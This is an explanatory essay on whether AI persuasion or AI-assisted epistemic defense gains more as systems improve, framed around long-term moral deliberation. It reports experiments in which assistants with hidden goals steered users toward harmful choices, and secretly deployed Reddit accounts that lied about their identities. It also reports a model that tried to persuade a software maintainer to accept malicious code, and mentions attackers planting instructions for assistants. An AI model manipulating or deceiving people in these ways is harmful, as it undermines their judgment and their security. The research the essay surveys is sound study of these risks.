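# The offense-defense balance between AI persuasion and AI-assisted epistemic defense

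## What is the contest between AI persuasion and AI-assisted defense?

AI persuasion is the use of AI systems to change what people believe or do. AI-assisted epistemic defense is the use of AI systems to help people notice and resist influence they would not want ("epistemic" means relating to knowledge and belief). Both draw on much the same abilities, since a system that can predict how a reader will react to an argument can help write the argument or help the reader examine it. It is an open question which use gains more as the systems improve. The answer matters especially to people trying to settle, over years or generations, what is true and what is worth wanting.

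A retired teacher is writing her will and wants to work out whether people who will live centuries from now have as strong a claim on her money as people who are poor today. She receives a friendly 8,000-word message written by an AI system, and she does not know who requested it. The message makes the case for future people and answers most of the objections she would have raised. She has her own AI adviser, which is a *defensive AI*, a system that advises, checks or filters on behalf of the person receiving a message. The adviser checks the factual claims and finds no errors. Should she change her mind? If she does, has she learned something, or has somebody steered her? The adviser is not much use to her unless it can help with the second question.

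### Persuasion, manipulation and endorsed change of mind

El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, distinguished rational persuasion from manipulation, and several later experiments adopted the distinction. They define *persuasion*, which includes both, as influence that shapes a belief or an action and that the person could at least in theory resist. This excludes threats and force. Rational persuasion works by giving people relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. *Manipulation* works by exploiting biases and mental shortcuts, or by misrepresenting information, in ways likely to damage the person's own decision-making. Deception is manipulation that plants a false belief. Manipulation can also work without one, as when a message gets someone to act by playing on their fear but contains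 nothing untrue.

Other writers use the words more narrowly. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, reserves "persuasion" for giving reasons that people can inspect and reject, and treats manipulation as something separate. The wider sense is more convenient for interpreting the evidence, because most experiments measure whether people changed their views and cannot distinguish which kind of influence was responsible.

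El-Sayed and colleagues also separate harm in the process from harm in the outcome. A sound process can lead to a bad outcome, as when a friend with good reasons convinces a parent to serve a nutritious meal to a child who, unknown to both of them, is allergic to an ingredient. Manipulation can also leave someone with a true belief or a healthier habit. For a *deliberator*, meaning a person or group trying to reach a considered view on a question of fact or value, the process also matters because, when nobody can check the answer, a sound process is most of the evidence that the answer is good.

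One way to test a process is to ask the person about it afterwards. An *endorsed change of mind* is one that the person would still approve of after learning how it happened. Suppose the teacher finds out that the sender tried 4,000 drafts on a simulation of her and chose the one that moved the simulation furthest. That would be *optimized persuasion*, in which someone searches for a message, or trains a system to produce it, because it brings about a chosen belief, whether or not the belief is true. She might reread the argument and decide that it is still sound, or she might feel that she no longer knows why she agreed with it.

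This test only partly matches the distinction between reasons and manipulation. People sign up for weight-loss coaching knowing that the coach will use more than evidence on them, and many would endorse the result. Influence can also change the person who does the endorsing, which weakens the test. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), published by the research organization Forethought, the philosopher William MacAskill imagines an extreme case, a future dictatorship whose citizens sincerely support their ruler because someone designed them to. Their approval is worthless as evidence, because approval counts only to the extent that the influence left the person able to disapprove. It is not obvious how an adviser could establish that from the outside.

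### When every statement is true

The teacher's adviser found no false claims, but that doesn't rule out manipulation. El-Sayed and colleagues concede that their distinction between rational persuasion and manipulation is "hard to sustain in practice", because most real attempts at influence mix the two. Their example is a fitness coach who cites the proven health benefits of exercise and also shames the client about their body. Their list of manipulative mechanisms includes cherry-picking, which requires no false statements. They add that arguments in technical language the audience cannot follow are manipulation disguised as rational persuasion, even if every step is correct.

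Selecting which considerations to present can be enough to change someone's beliefs substantially. If twelve independent considerations bear on the teacher's question, six on each side, and each should double the odds in its direction, then a teacher who starts at even odds and hears all twelve will end at even odds. If she hears only the six that favor future people and assumes there are no others, she will end at 64 to 1, or about 98% confidence. If she knew that the sender would have found six considerations for whichever answer it wanted, she should hardly move from even odds, but she can't tell from the message how the sender chose them. The adviser can correct the imbalance by supplying the other six if it knows them, but nobody knows every consideration that bears on a hard moral question.

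Selective argument also does not distinguish manipulation from honest persuasion, because every honest advocate argues selectively. A philosopher who defends a view in print, for example, makes the best case for it and leaves much of the other side to her critics.

Experimenters run into the same difficulty. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and India. In one condition, they told the model to use specific manipulative cues to pursue a covert goal. In another, they gave it the covert goal but told it not to invent misinformation or deceive the participant, though it is debatable whether a system can hide its goal from someone without deceiving them. The control group talked to no AI and read information cards that the researchers had picked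 to favor one option, so everyone in the study saw a one-sided case. The researchers called their outcome measure "persuasive efficacy" and avoided the word "manipulative" because the measure captures any change after the conversation, whichever kind of influence produced it.

They also found that the frequency of manipulative cues did not consistently predict whether people changed their beliefs or behavior. An adviser that only counted flattery and scare tactics would therefore be a poor guide to how much a message is likely to influence its reader.

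### The offense-defense balance

The study of war has an older version of the question of who wins such a contest. Whether offense or defense has the advantage depends on whether it is easier to take an enemy's territory or to hold one's own. Scholars of international security in the 1970s split this into two questions. The first is whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar to offset each dollar the other side spends on forces that could attack. The second is whether, with the forces both sides already have, it is better to strike first or to wait to be attacked.

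In persuasion, the *offense-defense balance* is how hard it is to manipulate someone compared with how hard it is to prevent that manipulation, given each side's resources. The spending question concerns computing power, money and the reader's attention. The timing question is whether a message has an advantage if it arrives before the adviser has said anything.

An advantage for the defense does not guarantee that people end up right. In war, strong defenses protect whoever holds the ground. In the First World War, the advantage of the defense made it very hard for Britain and France to push Germany out of French territory it had taken early on. Similarly, tools that make a mind hard to change would protect a false belief acquired first just as well as a true one.

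The balance also varies with each side's resources, the people and beliefs targeted, and the setting. A contest between a government with the best available model and a citizen with a free chatbot differs from one between equal systems. El-Sayed and colleagues note that core beliefs are particularly hard to shift, and that age, mental health and knowledge of the subject affect how susceptible people are. Akbulut and colleagues got different results in public policy, finance and health, and in different countries, and they warn against generalizing from one place to another.

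The contest also depends on what each side counts as success. In the largest public study, as Simon summarizes it, conversations with AI moved political attitudes by about 10 points on a 100-point scale. A shift measured just after a chat may be enough for an attacker who needs a single decision that afternoon, but of little use to one who wants a lasting conviction. The defender's goal matters too, because keeping someone's beliefs as they were and helping that person get closer to the truth can call for opposite advice.

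### Why the long reflection raises the stakes

MacAskill and his fellow philosopher Toby Ord have proposed a *long reflection*, a period in which humanity, safe from immediate catastrophe, works out its values before making irreversible choices, such as how to settle other star systems. The essay *For A Deep Reflection* opens with a passage from Ord's book *The Precipice* in which humanity first secures its long-term potential and then takes its time deciding which possible future would best fulfill it. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Long reflection* lists estimates of how long this should take, from Ord's "centuries (or more)" to MacAskill's suggestion of perhaps a million years.

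MacAskill wants a long reflection because people have made serious moral errors in the past. In an interview excerpted in *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020), he points to Aristotle, who was brilliant and morally serious but thought slavery justified. People today probably hold some views that are as bad. MacAskill imagines perhaps ten billion people spending 10,000 years debating what is of value, with as little as possible fixed in advance. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), he treats the long reflection as one version of a broader aim, a society that is on course for a near-best future without yet knowing what that future is. He lists collective deliberation, arranged so that better arguments win out over time, among the conditions that might help.

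MacAskill suggested that, as part of this plan, AI systems should do moral philosophy and give people arguments, perhaps even create new moral experiences for them, while people keep the final judgment about right and wrong, at least at first. AI-written arguments would then be one of the reflection's main sources of ideas, and a ban on AI persuasion would cut off that source. People would normally face long and able AI-written cases on moral questions, as the teacher did.

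Manipulation threatens such a project more than it threatens most human activities, in part because there is no agreed way to check the answers. If an AI system talks an engineer into a bad bridge design, the flaw eventually becomes apparent in the bridge. Moral conclusions have no such check, and even agreement may not provide one. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, MacAskill was very uncertain how far people would converge after reflecting, with possibilities ranging from large parts of humanity agreeing to eight billion people holding quite different views of the good. If people did reach wide agreement, outsiders could not easily tell whether it came from the best argument or the most effective campaign.

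A longer period can hurt or help the defense. Suppose that each year carries a 0.1% chance of a manipulation that permanently misleads the whole society. The chance of avoiding one is then about 37% over 1,000 years and about 1 in 22,000 over 10,000 years. These numbers are invented, and they assume that the risk stays constant and that nobody ever recovers. If people can recover, a longer debate helps because it gives them more chances to catch a mistake.

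Much therefore depends on whether errors stay correctable. MacAskill takes his definition of *global value lock-in* from Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman: after a certain moment, all powerful actors hold values from a much smaller set than was possible before, and are very unlikely to leave it. His essay for Forethought describes several ways this could happen. A dominant power could give an advanced AI the task of enforcing a constitution indefinitely. Individuals might one day be able to edit their own minds, and a zealot could make a belief immune to evidence. He also told 80,000 Hours that some believers might use future technology to keep rival views from ever reaching them. In that case, defensive tools would make the believers' errors permanent.

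Robin Hanson (2022), in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, questions whether the long reflection is a good goal. He doubts that expert deliberation has done much to change values in the past, and he argues that any central power strong enough to promote a long reflection could itself freeze values in place. This second objection also applies to epistemic defense, because an authority that decides which arguments are too manipulative for the public to hear would be such a power.

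### Two measures of a defense

An adviser could protect the teacher from all manipulation by telling her to ignore everything she receives, but she would also miss every good argument. In the passages from *What We Owe the Future* that Hanson quotes, MacAskill names reason, reflection and empathy, and persuading others by those means, as the most important ways moral views improve. Judging a defense therefore requires measuring both how much manipulation it stops and how much honest persuasion it stops. The harm from stopping honest persuasion is the *false-positive cost*.

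*LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) measured both. A *warden* is a second AI system that watches a conversation and privately warns the user when it detects signs of manipulation. In the study, 120 people made decisions, such as which of two candidates to hire, after talking to an AI system. When that system had a hidden goal, people made the choice it promoted 65.4% of the time without the warden and 30.4% with it. When the system was honest, the warden lowered the share of people who made the appropriate choice by 8.6 percentage points. In the hiring task, for instance, it too often flagged ordinary discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses as manipulation.

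Whether the warden's gain of 35 points outweighs its loss of 8.6 depends on how common manipulation is. If one conversation in ten is manipulative, then in 1,000 conversations the warden prevents 35 bad decisions and causes about 77. The two effects cancel out when roughly one conversation in five is manipulative. This calculation treats every bad decision as equally harmful, and it probably overstates the harm the warden causes, because some of the people who turned down an honest request for access to their files offered a sensible narrower alternative.

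A false alarm could do much more harm on moral questions than in a hiring exercise. An adviser in Aristotle's Athens that flagged every appeal to sympathy for slaves as emotional manipulation would have helped keep its user wrong about slavery.

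## How persuasive are AI systems now?

The strength of AI persuasion partly determines how many false alarms people should accept from a defense against it. In short text conversations with willing participants, AI systems now shift people's views further than champion debaters and professional fundraisers do. There is much less evidence that they change people's minds outside experiments, and researchers disagree about what that means.

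### AI against expert persuaders

The best evidence comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK government's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. It reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants discussed one of ten British policy proposals, typically for about 14 minutes, with a human or an AI system trying to win their support. The researchers did not tell them which. Participants rated their agreement with the proposal from 0 to 100 before and after, and a control group chatted with an AI about something neutral. The systems included Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5.4, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.20.

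The first experiment compared AI with ordinary people, winners of an online persuasion tournament, and debaters who had competed at world championships. The debaters had time to research the issues, held about five practice conversations each, and competed for bonuses of £1,000. The AI systems still moved people 6.0 points further than the debaters. Across the first two experiments, AI moved views by an average of 13.9 points compared with the control group. Of the people who initially opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human persuader, depending on the group.

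Debaters are trained to impress judges, so they may not be the best at changing a stranger's mind. For the third experiment, the researchers hired 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations. AI beat them by 5.9 points.

The fourth experiment measured behavior. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children, a charity for which the same firm had raised more than £800,000. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, points out that people may treat fractions of a pound differently from a real donation.

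When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect on attitudes had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of the human persuaders was too small to detect. Neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision. This is fairly reassuring for someone who takes years to reach a view, provided the persuader talks to her only once.

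### Holding AI to human speed

The second experiment examined why AI was ahead. In the first, the debaters wrote 54 words per message on average and took 95 seconds to reply, while the AI systems wrote nearly 300 words and replied in under a second.

The researchers first gave 43 debaters a coaching tool that let them practice against the AI that had beaten them, review their own results, and see what the AI would have written at key moments. The coached debaters still finished 4.1 points behind the AI.

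The researchers then restricted the AI by delaying its replies to match the debaters' pace and telling it to write messages of about the same length as theirs. Because models follow word limits only loosely, the researchers adjusted the requested length each day until the running average was close to the target. The restricted AI averaged 55 words per message and 92 seconds per reply. It finished 4.2 points behind the unrestricted AI, level with the coached debaters.

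So AI's advantage over these experts seems to come from how much it can write in the time available. The unrestricted AI made about 37 fact-checkable claims per conversation and the slowed one about 12. Participants rated the slowed AI's arguments as weaker and said they had learned less from it. Their ratings of how well it understood them fell only about half as much, and they found it more human. The number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect across all the human and AI groups in the first two experiments. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers could no longer detect a difference in persuasive effect between humans and AI.

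The restriction changed length and speed together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Subtracting 4.2 points from an average of about 14 leaves roughly 10, so an AI held to human speed is still as persuasive as a coached champion debater, and it can hold many conversations at once.

Hackenburg and colleagues offer several explanations for why more claims persuade more, but they cannot distinguish between them with their data. Each claim might add a little weight. A longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that a particular person finds convincing. Or people might treat the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong. The explanation matters to someone weighing the arguments. If each claim adds weight because it is good evidence, she is learning something, although all 37 claims may favor the same side. If she is responding only to the number of claims,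 the AI is exploiting a mental shortcut, and the same number of bad arguments might work as well.

Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and participants' sense that their partner had "lied or made things up" was almost unrelated to how many of the claims were false. These findings favor the less flattering explanations.

### Training, prompting and accuracy

An earlier and larger study tested what makes one AI system more persuasive than another. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025), 19 language models argued with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues.

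GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in a live conversation than in a 200-word written message, and GPT-4.5 was 52% more persuasive. The most effective of the eight prompts tested told the model to concentrate on facts and evidence. It moved people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a prompt that simply told the model to be as persuasive as it could. Prompts based on moral reframing (presenting a position in terms of the listener's own values) and deep canvassing (drawing people out about their experiences) were less effective than the simple prompt.

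The researchers also trained a model to predict how far each possible reply would shift a person's view. At every turn, the persuading system drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that anyone can download, from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The method added much less to the leading commercial models, perhaps because their drafts were more alike.

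Scale made a smaller difference than many people had feared. Using ten times as much computing power in training would add an estimated 1.6 points. Two versions of GPT-4o that were thought to be the same size differed by 3.5 points, apparently because OpenAI had changed its post-training, the training that shapes how a model behaves after it has learned from large amounts of text. For the offense-defense balance, the small model's improvement may be the more worrying result, because safeguards at the leading companies do not constrain an attacker who can download a model and train it to persuade.

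Overall, 81% of the models' claims were rated accurate in fact-checking, but the changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to concentrate on facts, its share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. In the most persuasive combinations of model, prompt and training, about 30% of claims were inaccurate, and the estimated persuasive effect was 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who were initially opposed.

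The falsehoods do not appear to explain why the models were persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make things up, its accuracy fell slightly and it became no more persuasive. A model pushed to produce many facts probably runs short of true ones and includes false ones. A defensive AI that removed every false claim would therefore make the conversation more accurate, but it might not make it much less persuasive, since most of the claims would remain.

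### Personal information and the label "AI"

Tailoring arguments to the individual, which many people expect to make AI most dangerous, made it only slightly more persuasive in the 2025 study. Hackenburg and colleagues tested three ways of tailoring, which added 0.43 points on average. None added more than 1 point.

Francesco Salvi and colleagues had 900 people debate either a human or GPT-4, and reported in 2025 that GPT-4 clearly out-persuaded humans only when it had basic demographic facts about its opponent. This can be reconciled with the larger study's finding, because Salvi's comparison was with human debaters, and the difference between GPT-4 with and without the facts could also have been small.

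Both studies also gave the models fairly little information about the people they were trying to persuade. Hackenburg's models received at most an attitude score, a short written explanation of the person's view, and nine demographic and political details. An assistant that had handled someone's letters and heard her worries for five years would have information about which arguments had persuaded her before. These experiments are weak evidence of how persuasive such an assistant could be.

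An AI's persuasiveness also depends on whether people know it is an AI. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which an AI wrote all the replies but some participants believed they were talking to a human. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Many thought an AI had no real opinion that they could change, so they saw little point in arguing. The topics were light, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening, but the result casts doubt on the idea that a "written by AI" label will put people on their guard.

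### When the AI hides its aim

In most of these studies, the AI argued openly for a position. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, tested an assistant that appeared to help the user while pursuing a hidden goal. The 233 participants considered hypothetical financial choices, such as purchases, or emotional ones, such as how to handle a conflict. Each choice had one good option and three harmful ones, which participants rated before and after talking to an assistant. One version of the assistant tried to benefit the user, another had a hidden goal of promoting a harmful option, and a third had the same hidden goal plus a set of manipulation tactics from the psychological literature.

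When the assistant had only the hidden goal, participants shifted toward a harmful option in about 61% of financial cases and 42% of emotional ones. With the honest assistant, they did so in 13% of emotional cases and in either 36% (the paper's abstract) or 28% (its results section) of financial cases. Whichever financial figure is correct, the hidden goal added at least 25 percentage points.

The tactics from psychology added almost nothing to the number of harmful shifts, so a company or an intruder would only need to be able to give the assistant a goal, without any expertise in manipulation. Most participants failed to notice the manipulation, and more than three-quarters of those who talked to a manipulative assistant found it helpful. The tactics did make the assistant easier to spot. In the financial cases, 29% of participants mentioned signs of an ulterior motive when the assistant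 used tactics as well as having a hidden goal, compared with 13% when it had only the hidden goal.

These choices were hypothetical, so participants had little to lose by taking bad advice about a purchase. On the other hand, the researchers had screened out people at psychological risk, who may be easier to manipulate than those who took part.

### From the laboratory to the world

If AI is this persuasive, there should be signs of it in public life. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looked for them and found almost none. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated ads in the 2026 US midterm elections. Republicans spent about 90% of that, but they lost badly and finished about four points below their polls in key races. None of the five foreign influence operations in OpenAI's first report on them, in 2024, gained a real audience. Some used ChatGPT to write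 replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

Some of this evidence is weaker than the rest. Polls miss for many reasons, ads made with AI's help don't show how persuasive a conversation with an AI is, and the 2024 operations used models that are now old. Tadepalli's most useful evidence comes from a campaign that sent voters text messages from a chatbot. Only 1.7% of them replied, and 10% to 20% of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more. If the chatbot had moved everyone who replied by 10 points, as in the experiments, the average shift across all the voters texted would have been 0.17 points.

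Tadepalli calls the experiments "easy-mode persuasion" because participants have agreed to pay attention and tend to treat the AI as a trustworthy source. Simon similarly thinks that changing a person's mind in conversation is much easier than winning their attention or shifting settled views. He cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional methods. The saving is much smaller than the low price of AI text would suggest.

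Linch, who writes for Forethought, has tried to put both kinds of evidence on one scale. In October 2026 he placed AI persuasion, broadly defined, between the median human and the median professional. By December, in *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion* (2026), he rated it between expert and peak human level in the laboratory, but still between the median human and the median professional in the real world. One of his reasons for the lower rating is that industries that rely on persuasion have adopted AI at about the normal rate for office work. If AI sold or negotiated as well as professionals do, he would expect those industries to have adopted it as fast as software companies have.

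The strongest field evidence that AI systems are persuasive comes from researchers in Zurich who secretly posted AI-written arguments on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. Linch reports that the AI accounts ranked at about the 98th percentile of the forum's users. They also lied freely, with one posing as a rape victim and another as a trauma counselor. Linch thinks the dishonesty makes the experiment more realistic, since anyone using AI for serious harm would lie too. But the forum's users had asked for counterarguments, so this was another setting where the AI did not have to win anyone's attention.

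Another reply is to look at attempts that target a few people, which would not show up in polls, instead of at public failures. The UK AI Security Institute's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) lists reports of state-linked groups using AI to build false identities and get hired, and of extremists using it to expand recruitment. In one of the institute's tests, a model working on a cybersecurity task tried to persuade the maintainer of a software project to accept malicious code. But the institute notes that these examples do not establish how effective this kind of influence is.

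Binder (2026) argues in *Persuasion as Market Making* that the most common and easiest way to persuade someone to do something is to find an action that benefits you both and show them honestly that it does. In Binder's view, the usual picture of persuasion as a dark art misses this. An AI that was very good at finding such actions could be extremely persuasive without deceiving anyone. This works best for deals and joint projects. It is less clear how it would apply to a question such as what the teacher owes to people who don't yet exist, where her view of her own interests may be part of the dispute.

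For deliberators, the laboratory results are probably a better guide than the election results, because deliberators have already decided to pay attention. Campaigns struggle to get attention from voters, who can ignore a text message. The teacher has chosen to read 8,000 words, and people in a long reflection would seek out the best arguments they could find, many of them written by AI. Anyone who asks an AI assistant for advice, the situation Sabour and colleagues imitated, has also chosen to pay attention.

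### What nobody has tested

No study has tested what happens when a system far more capable than a person argues with them for months about their deepest values. The 2026 experiments used strangers, text, and policies on which many participants had no fixed view. Hackenburg and colleagues say future work should test whether repeated conversations sustain or compound the effects. *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* (Gausen, 2025) describes longer studies of people who talk to AI companions, but those studies measured attachment more than argument.

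The effect of repeated conversations could be much larger or smaller than a simple extrapolation suggests. If each conversation left a lasting shift of 1.9 points, as in the 2026 follow-up, and these shifts added up, 20 conversations would move someone 38 points. If later conversations only renewed the effect of the first, the total shift would stay at about 2 points. Core values might also be much harder to change than opinions about policy, or they might change once a persuader had spent months learning what supports them.

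Ethics will limit how much researchers can learn about long-term persuasion. Sabour and colleagues could explain the correct choice to participants at the end of the session, but nobody knows how to restore the values a person held before months of skilled argument, or whether she would want them back. Linch nonetheless expects that AI could soon exceed the best human persuaders. His examples include politicians, diplomats and the founder of a religion, who built relationships and movements over years. An experiment using 14-minute conversations about British policy does not measure that ability.

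## What would a defensive AI do for its user?

The people in most of those experiments faced the persuader alone. A defensive AI could help its user before she reads a message, while she reads it, or after she has read it but before she acts. Helping early can stop a manipulative message from having any effect, but the AI then has only the text and the sender to go on. If it helps later, it can also take account of how she responded, but the message may already have changed her mind.

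Most of the detailed proposals come from Forethought. Its *Design Sketches* (2025) covers tools that help large groups work out what to trust, and its *Design Sketches* (2026) covers tools for individuals, which Forethought calls "angels-on-the-shoulder". Both describe what near-term AI could do, in the hope that someone will build it. Other researchers have built some of the parts, and their results show which steps are difficult.

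### Before she reads it

*Guardian Angels* (2025), by Gwern Branwen, who writes about AI, proposes an AI that screens everything sent to its user. Gwern's great-aunt no longer trusted herself to recognize phone scams, so her daughter screened all her calls. Gwern expects to be in the same position within a few years, facing AI-written messages too clever to judge, and wants an AI to screen them.

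The AI would be a model of its user. Developers would further train a language model on her emails, chat logs and notes until it could predict what she would write and choose. It would read her messages before she did and look for advanced attacks, such as fraud aimed at her personally or networks of fake media that back each other up. When it was unsure what she would want, it would ask her and train on the answer, so that over time she got only a few hard questions a day. One of Gwern's principles, "mental sovereignty", is that the AI must not steer her in any way that doesn't come from her. Gwern thinks designers should budget more than $1,000 a month at 2026 prices, and rates confidence in the whole proposal as "possible".

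Gwern also argues that such a model would be hard to hijack. A general-purpose assistant serves anybody, so it may follow instructions that an attacker puts in a message. A model with one person's identity would treat those instructions as she would treat a phishing email. Readers who replied to *Guardian Angels* on the forum LessWrong had doubts. One expected attackers to find tricks suited to the new design, such as posing as a source of information about the user's own personality. Another pointed out that a copy of someone's values is not automatically her ally, because if she cares about her own comfort, the copy may care about its own. A third asked which of her desires the AI should serve when they conflict. For example, someone losing her faith might want help staying in her religion one month and leaving it the next.

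A deliberator that copies its user accurately enough to predict her would also share her weaknesses, so an argument that fooled her could fool the copy too. Gwern wants the copy to match her values but do better work than she would. One commenter objects that the proposal's phrase "with higher quality" hides nearly all of the difficulty of making AI trustworthy.

Ranking is a milder form of screening. Forethought's *aligned recommender* would collect articles and posts from many sources and put first those the user would still be glad to have read weeks later. It would learn this from her ratings a few days after reading, occasional interviews, and what she was naturally drawn to. Getting reliable data is the hardest part, because people often can't tell which reading did them good. Manipulation could also distort the ratings by changing the user herself.

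A tool can also be used to assess the sender. *Reliability tracking* would gather a public figure's past statements, sort a sample of them into factual claims, predictions and promises, and check each against primary sources or later events. Readers would see a separate score for each type of claim, with a warning for people with bad records. Forethought estimates that assessing one person's record would cost between a few cents and hundreds of dollars. The hardest step is scoring claims that are vague or have no agreed answer, including most claims about what is valuable. A speaker could also protect a good score by saying only dull things or deleting old mistakes.

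New senders have no record. *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?* (2026) gives an example in which a Llama 3.3 model rated an unfamiliar website low in credibility because it could find no information about the site. The rating agreed with a professional rating service's, but an honest new website could have received the same rating.

### While she reads it

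*Provenance tracing* would show where a claim came from. The tool would break a document into claims, follow the citations behind each one to the original data, and look for weak links, such as sources that cite each other in a circle. The reader could open a tree of sources or a one-screen summary of why the claim seems solid or disputed. Forethought's main technical worry is that errors accumulate when a model makes many judgments in a row. If its errors are independent, a model that gets each link right 95% of the time gets all five links in a chain right only 77% of the time.

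Checking even one link between a claim and its source can be difficult. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) tested automatic checks on numbers in papers written by AI research agents. The simplest check, which only looked for a matching value in the source material, accepted at least 87% of the claims that had the wrong source or none. A stricter check's approvals were much more reliable, but it failed to approve many good claims. *SemanticCite* (2025) instead shows the reader the passages of the cited work that best support or contradict the claim, so that she can judge for herself.

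*Community notes for everything* would extend a system that already runs on the social network X, where volunteers attach short corrections to misleading posts and other volunteers rate them. The scoring rule favors notes rated helpful by people who usually disagree, so a majority from one political side isn't enough (Li and Bakker, 2026, *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*). AI systems have been allowed to propose notes since September 2025, though people still decide which ones appear. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who work on the system, report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* that a single AI writer produced 52% of the notes shown in June 2026.

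Forethought proposes that AI predict which notes a broad range of readers will find helpful, so that a note could appear before people rate it. This prediction is the step most likely to go wrong, but waiting for people's ratings is slow. Miller and colleagues found that half of the posts were more than three hours old when they entered even the largest pool open to AI writers, and a note needs about ten ratings before it can appear. Li and Bakker found that their AI writer had its clearest advantage over human writers on subjects such as health, where authoritative sources exist. Moral questions have few such sources, and on many of them no note would satisfy both sides.

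*Rhetoric highlighting* is meant for subtler problems. The tool would identify the claims a text makes or implies and compare them with any works it cites. It would also run classifiers for loaded language, selective quotation and similar techniques, then select the findings worth showing. She would see these as underlined phrases with one-line explanations. Forethought calculates that an hour's reading could take 3 million tokens (the word fragments that language models process) and cost anywhere from a dollar to hundreds of dollars.

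The classifiers are the weak step. In *Vigil*, Kang, Noels and De Bie (2026) built a browser extension of this kind and tested it with GPT-4o on news articles that human annotators had marked for 14 propaganda techniques. The annotators had marked about 63% of the techniques it reported. It found about 46% of the techniques they had marked, as implied by its overall score of 0.533, which combines the two percentages. *A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification* (2026) reports an even lower overall score, about 0.42, for a classifier that looks for 23 techniques in nine languages. Newer models may do better.

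Another kind of tool would predict how far a message will move its reader, regardless of the techniques it uses. The persuaders in the large 2025 study used such a predictor to choose their replies, and a defender could run one on incoming messages. *A Hybrid Theory and Data-driven Approach to Persuasion Detection* (2025) had language models rate online arguments on qualities such as interest and shareability, then used the ratings to predict which arguments changed someone's mind. But text alone is limited evidence. *Persuasion Index* (2026) found that direct address and rhetorical questions did not reliably distinguish the more persuasive arguments, and suggests that their effect depends on the audience's existing attitudes and on the setting. A good predictor would therefore need a model of the particular reader, such as Gwern's. Even then, a large predicted effect would not prove manipulation,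 because an excellent argument should also have one.

### Before she acts on it

*Deep briefing* would prepare the user for a decision as a chief of staff might. The AI would ask her what she was deciding, search her email and other records for context, and do background research. It would then look for precedents, work out who had a stake in the outcome, and test the options for weak points. It would give her a short brief on the main options and tradeoffs, with a confidence level for each point and more detail on request. Forethought sees two hard steps, which are collecting the relevant context, much of which people struggle to put into words, and analyzing unusual situations, which current models handle worse than standard ones.

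*Reflection scaffolding* would help her examine her own thinking. It would use her journals, voice notes, calendar and, if she agreed, video from which it could read her emotions to build a "psychological map" of her, encrypted on her own device. She would see little of this work, because the AI would mostly let her talk, adding a question or an objection where it might help her separate what she wants from what she thinks she should want. Choosing the question is the hard part, since a question can steer someone as effectively as an argument. Forethought also worries that the people with the most to gain, such as powerful decision-makers with fixed beliefs, would be among the least likely to use it.

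Forethought's *guardian angel*, unlike Gwern's, watches what the user is about to do. It would monitor her typing, messages and calendar for signs of common mistakes and of being tired, rushed or upset. Depending on how serious the problem looked, it could do nothing, show a faint visual cue, ask a gentle question, give an explicit warning or, with her prior permission, alert someone she trusted. The main difficulty is detecting mistakes reliably, because people will switch off a tool that interrupts them needlessly.

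All three tools need intimate knowledge of their user, which could also be used against her. Forethought acknowledges closely related designs, "something like 'fallen angels'", that constrain or manipulate people's choices instead of helping them choose. It does not describe these in detail, but they would need few new components. For example, a guardian angel that detected the teacher's exhaustion would suggest leaving the decision until morning, while a fallen one would use the same detector to pick the best moment to ask her for money.

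### One message from start to finish

Suppose a charity called the Far Horizon Trust sends the teacher a two-page message asking her to leave it her house in her will. According to the message, a study found that a dollar spent on the far future does 100 times as much good as a dollar spent now. The study is real, but the figure of 100 was one of its assumptions. The message also calls people who leave everything to their relatives short-sighted, gives three true arguments for helping future people and none against, and promises that a donor will match any bequest signed by Friday. As in the earlier example, the sender picked the message from 4,000 drafts tested on a simulation of the teacher.

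Gwern's screening AI would stop the message if the charity were fake, but this charity is real. The teacher has been writing about future generations for months, so a model of her would probably predict that she would welcome the message. A recommender would rank it highly for the same reason. If the charity is new, a reliability tracker can show only that the charity has no track record.

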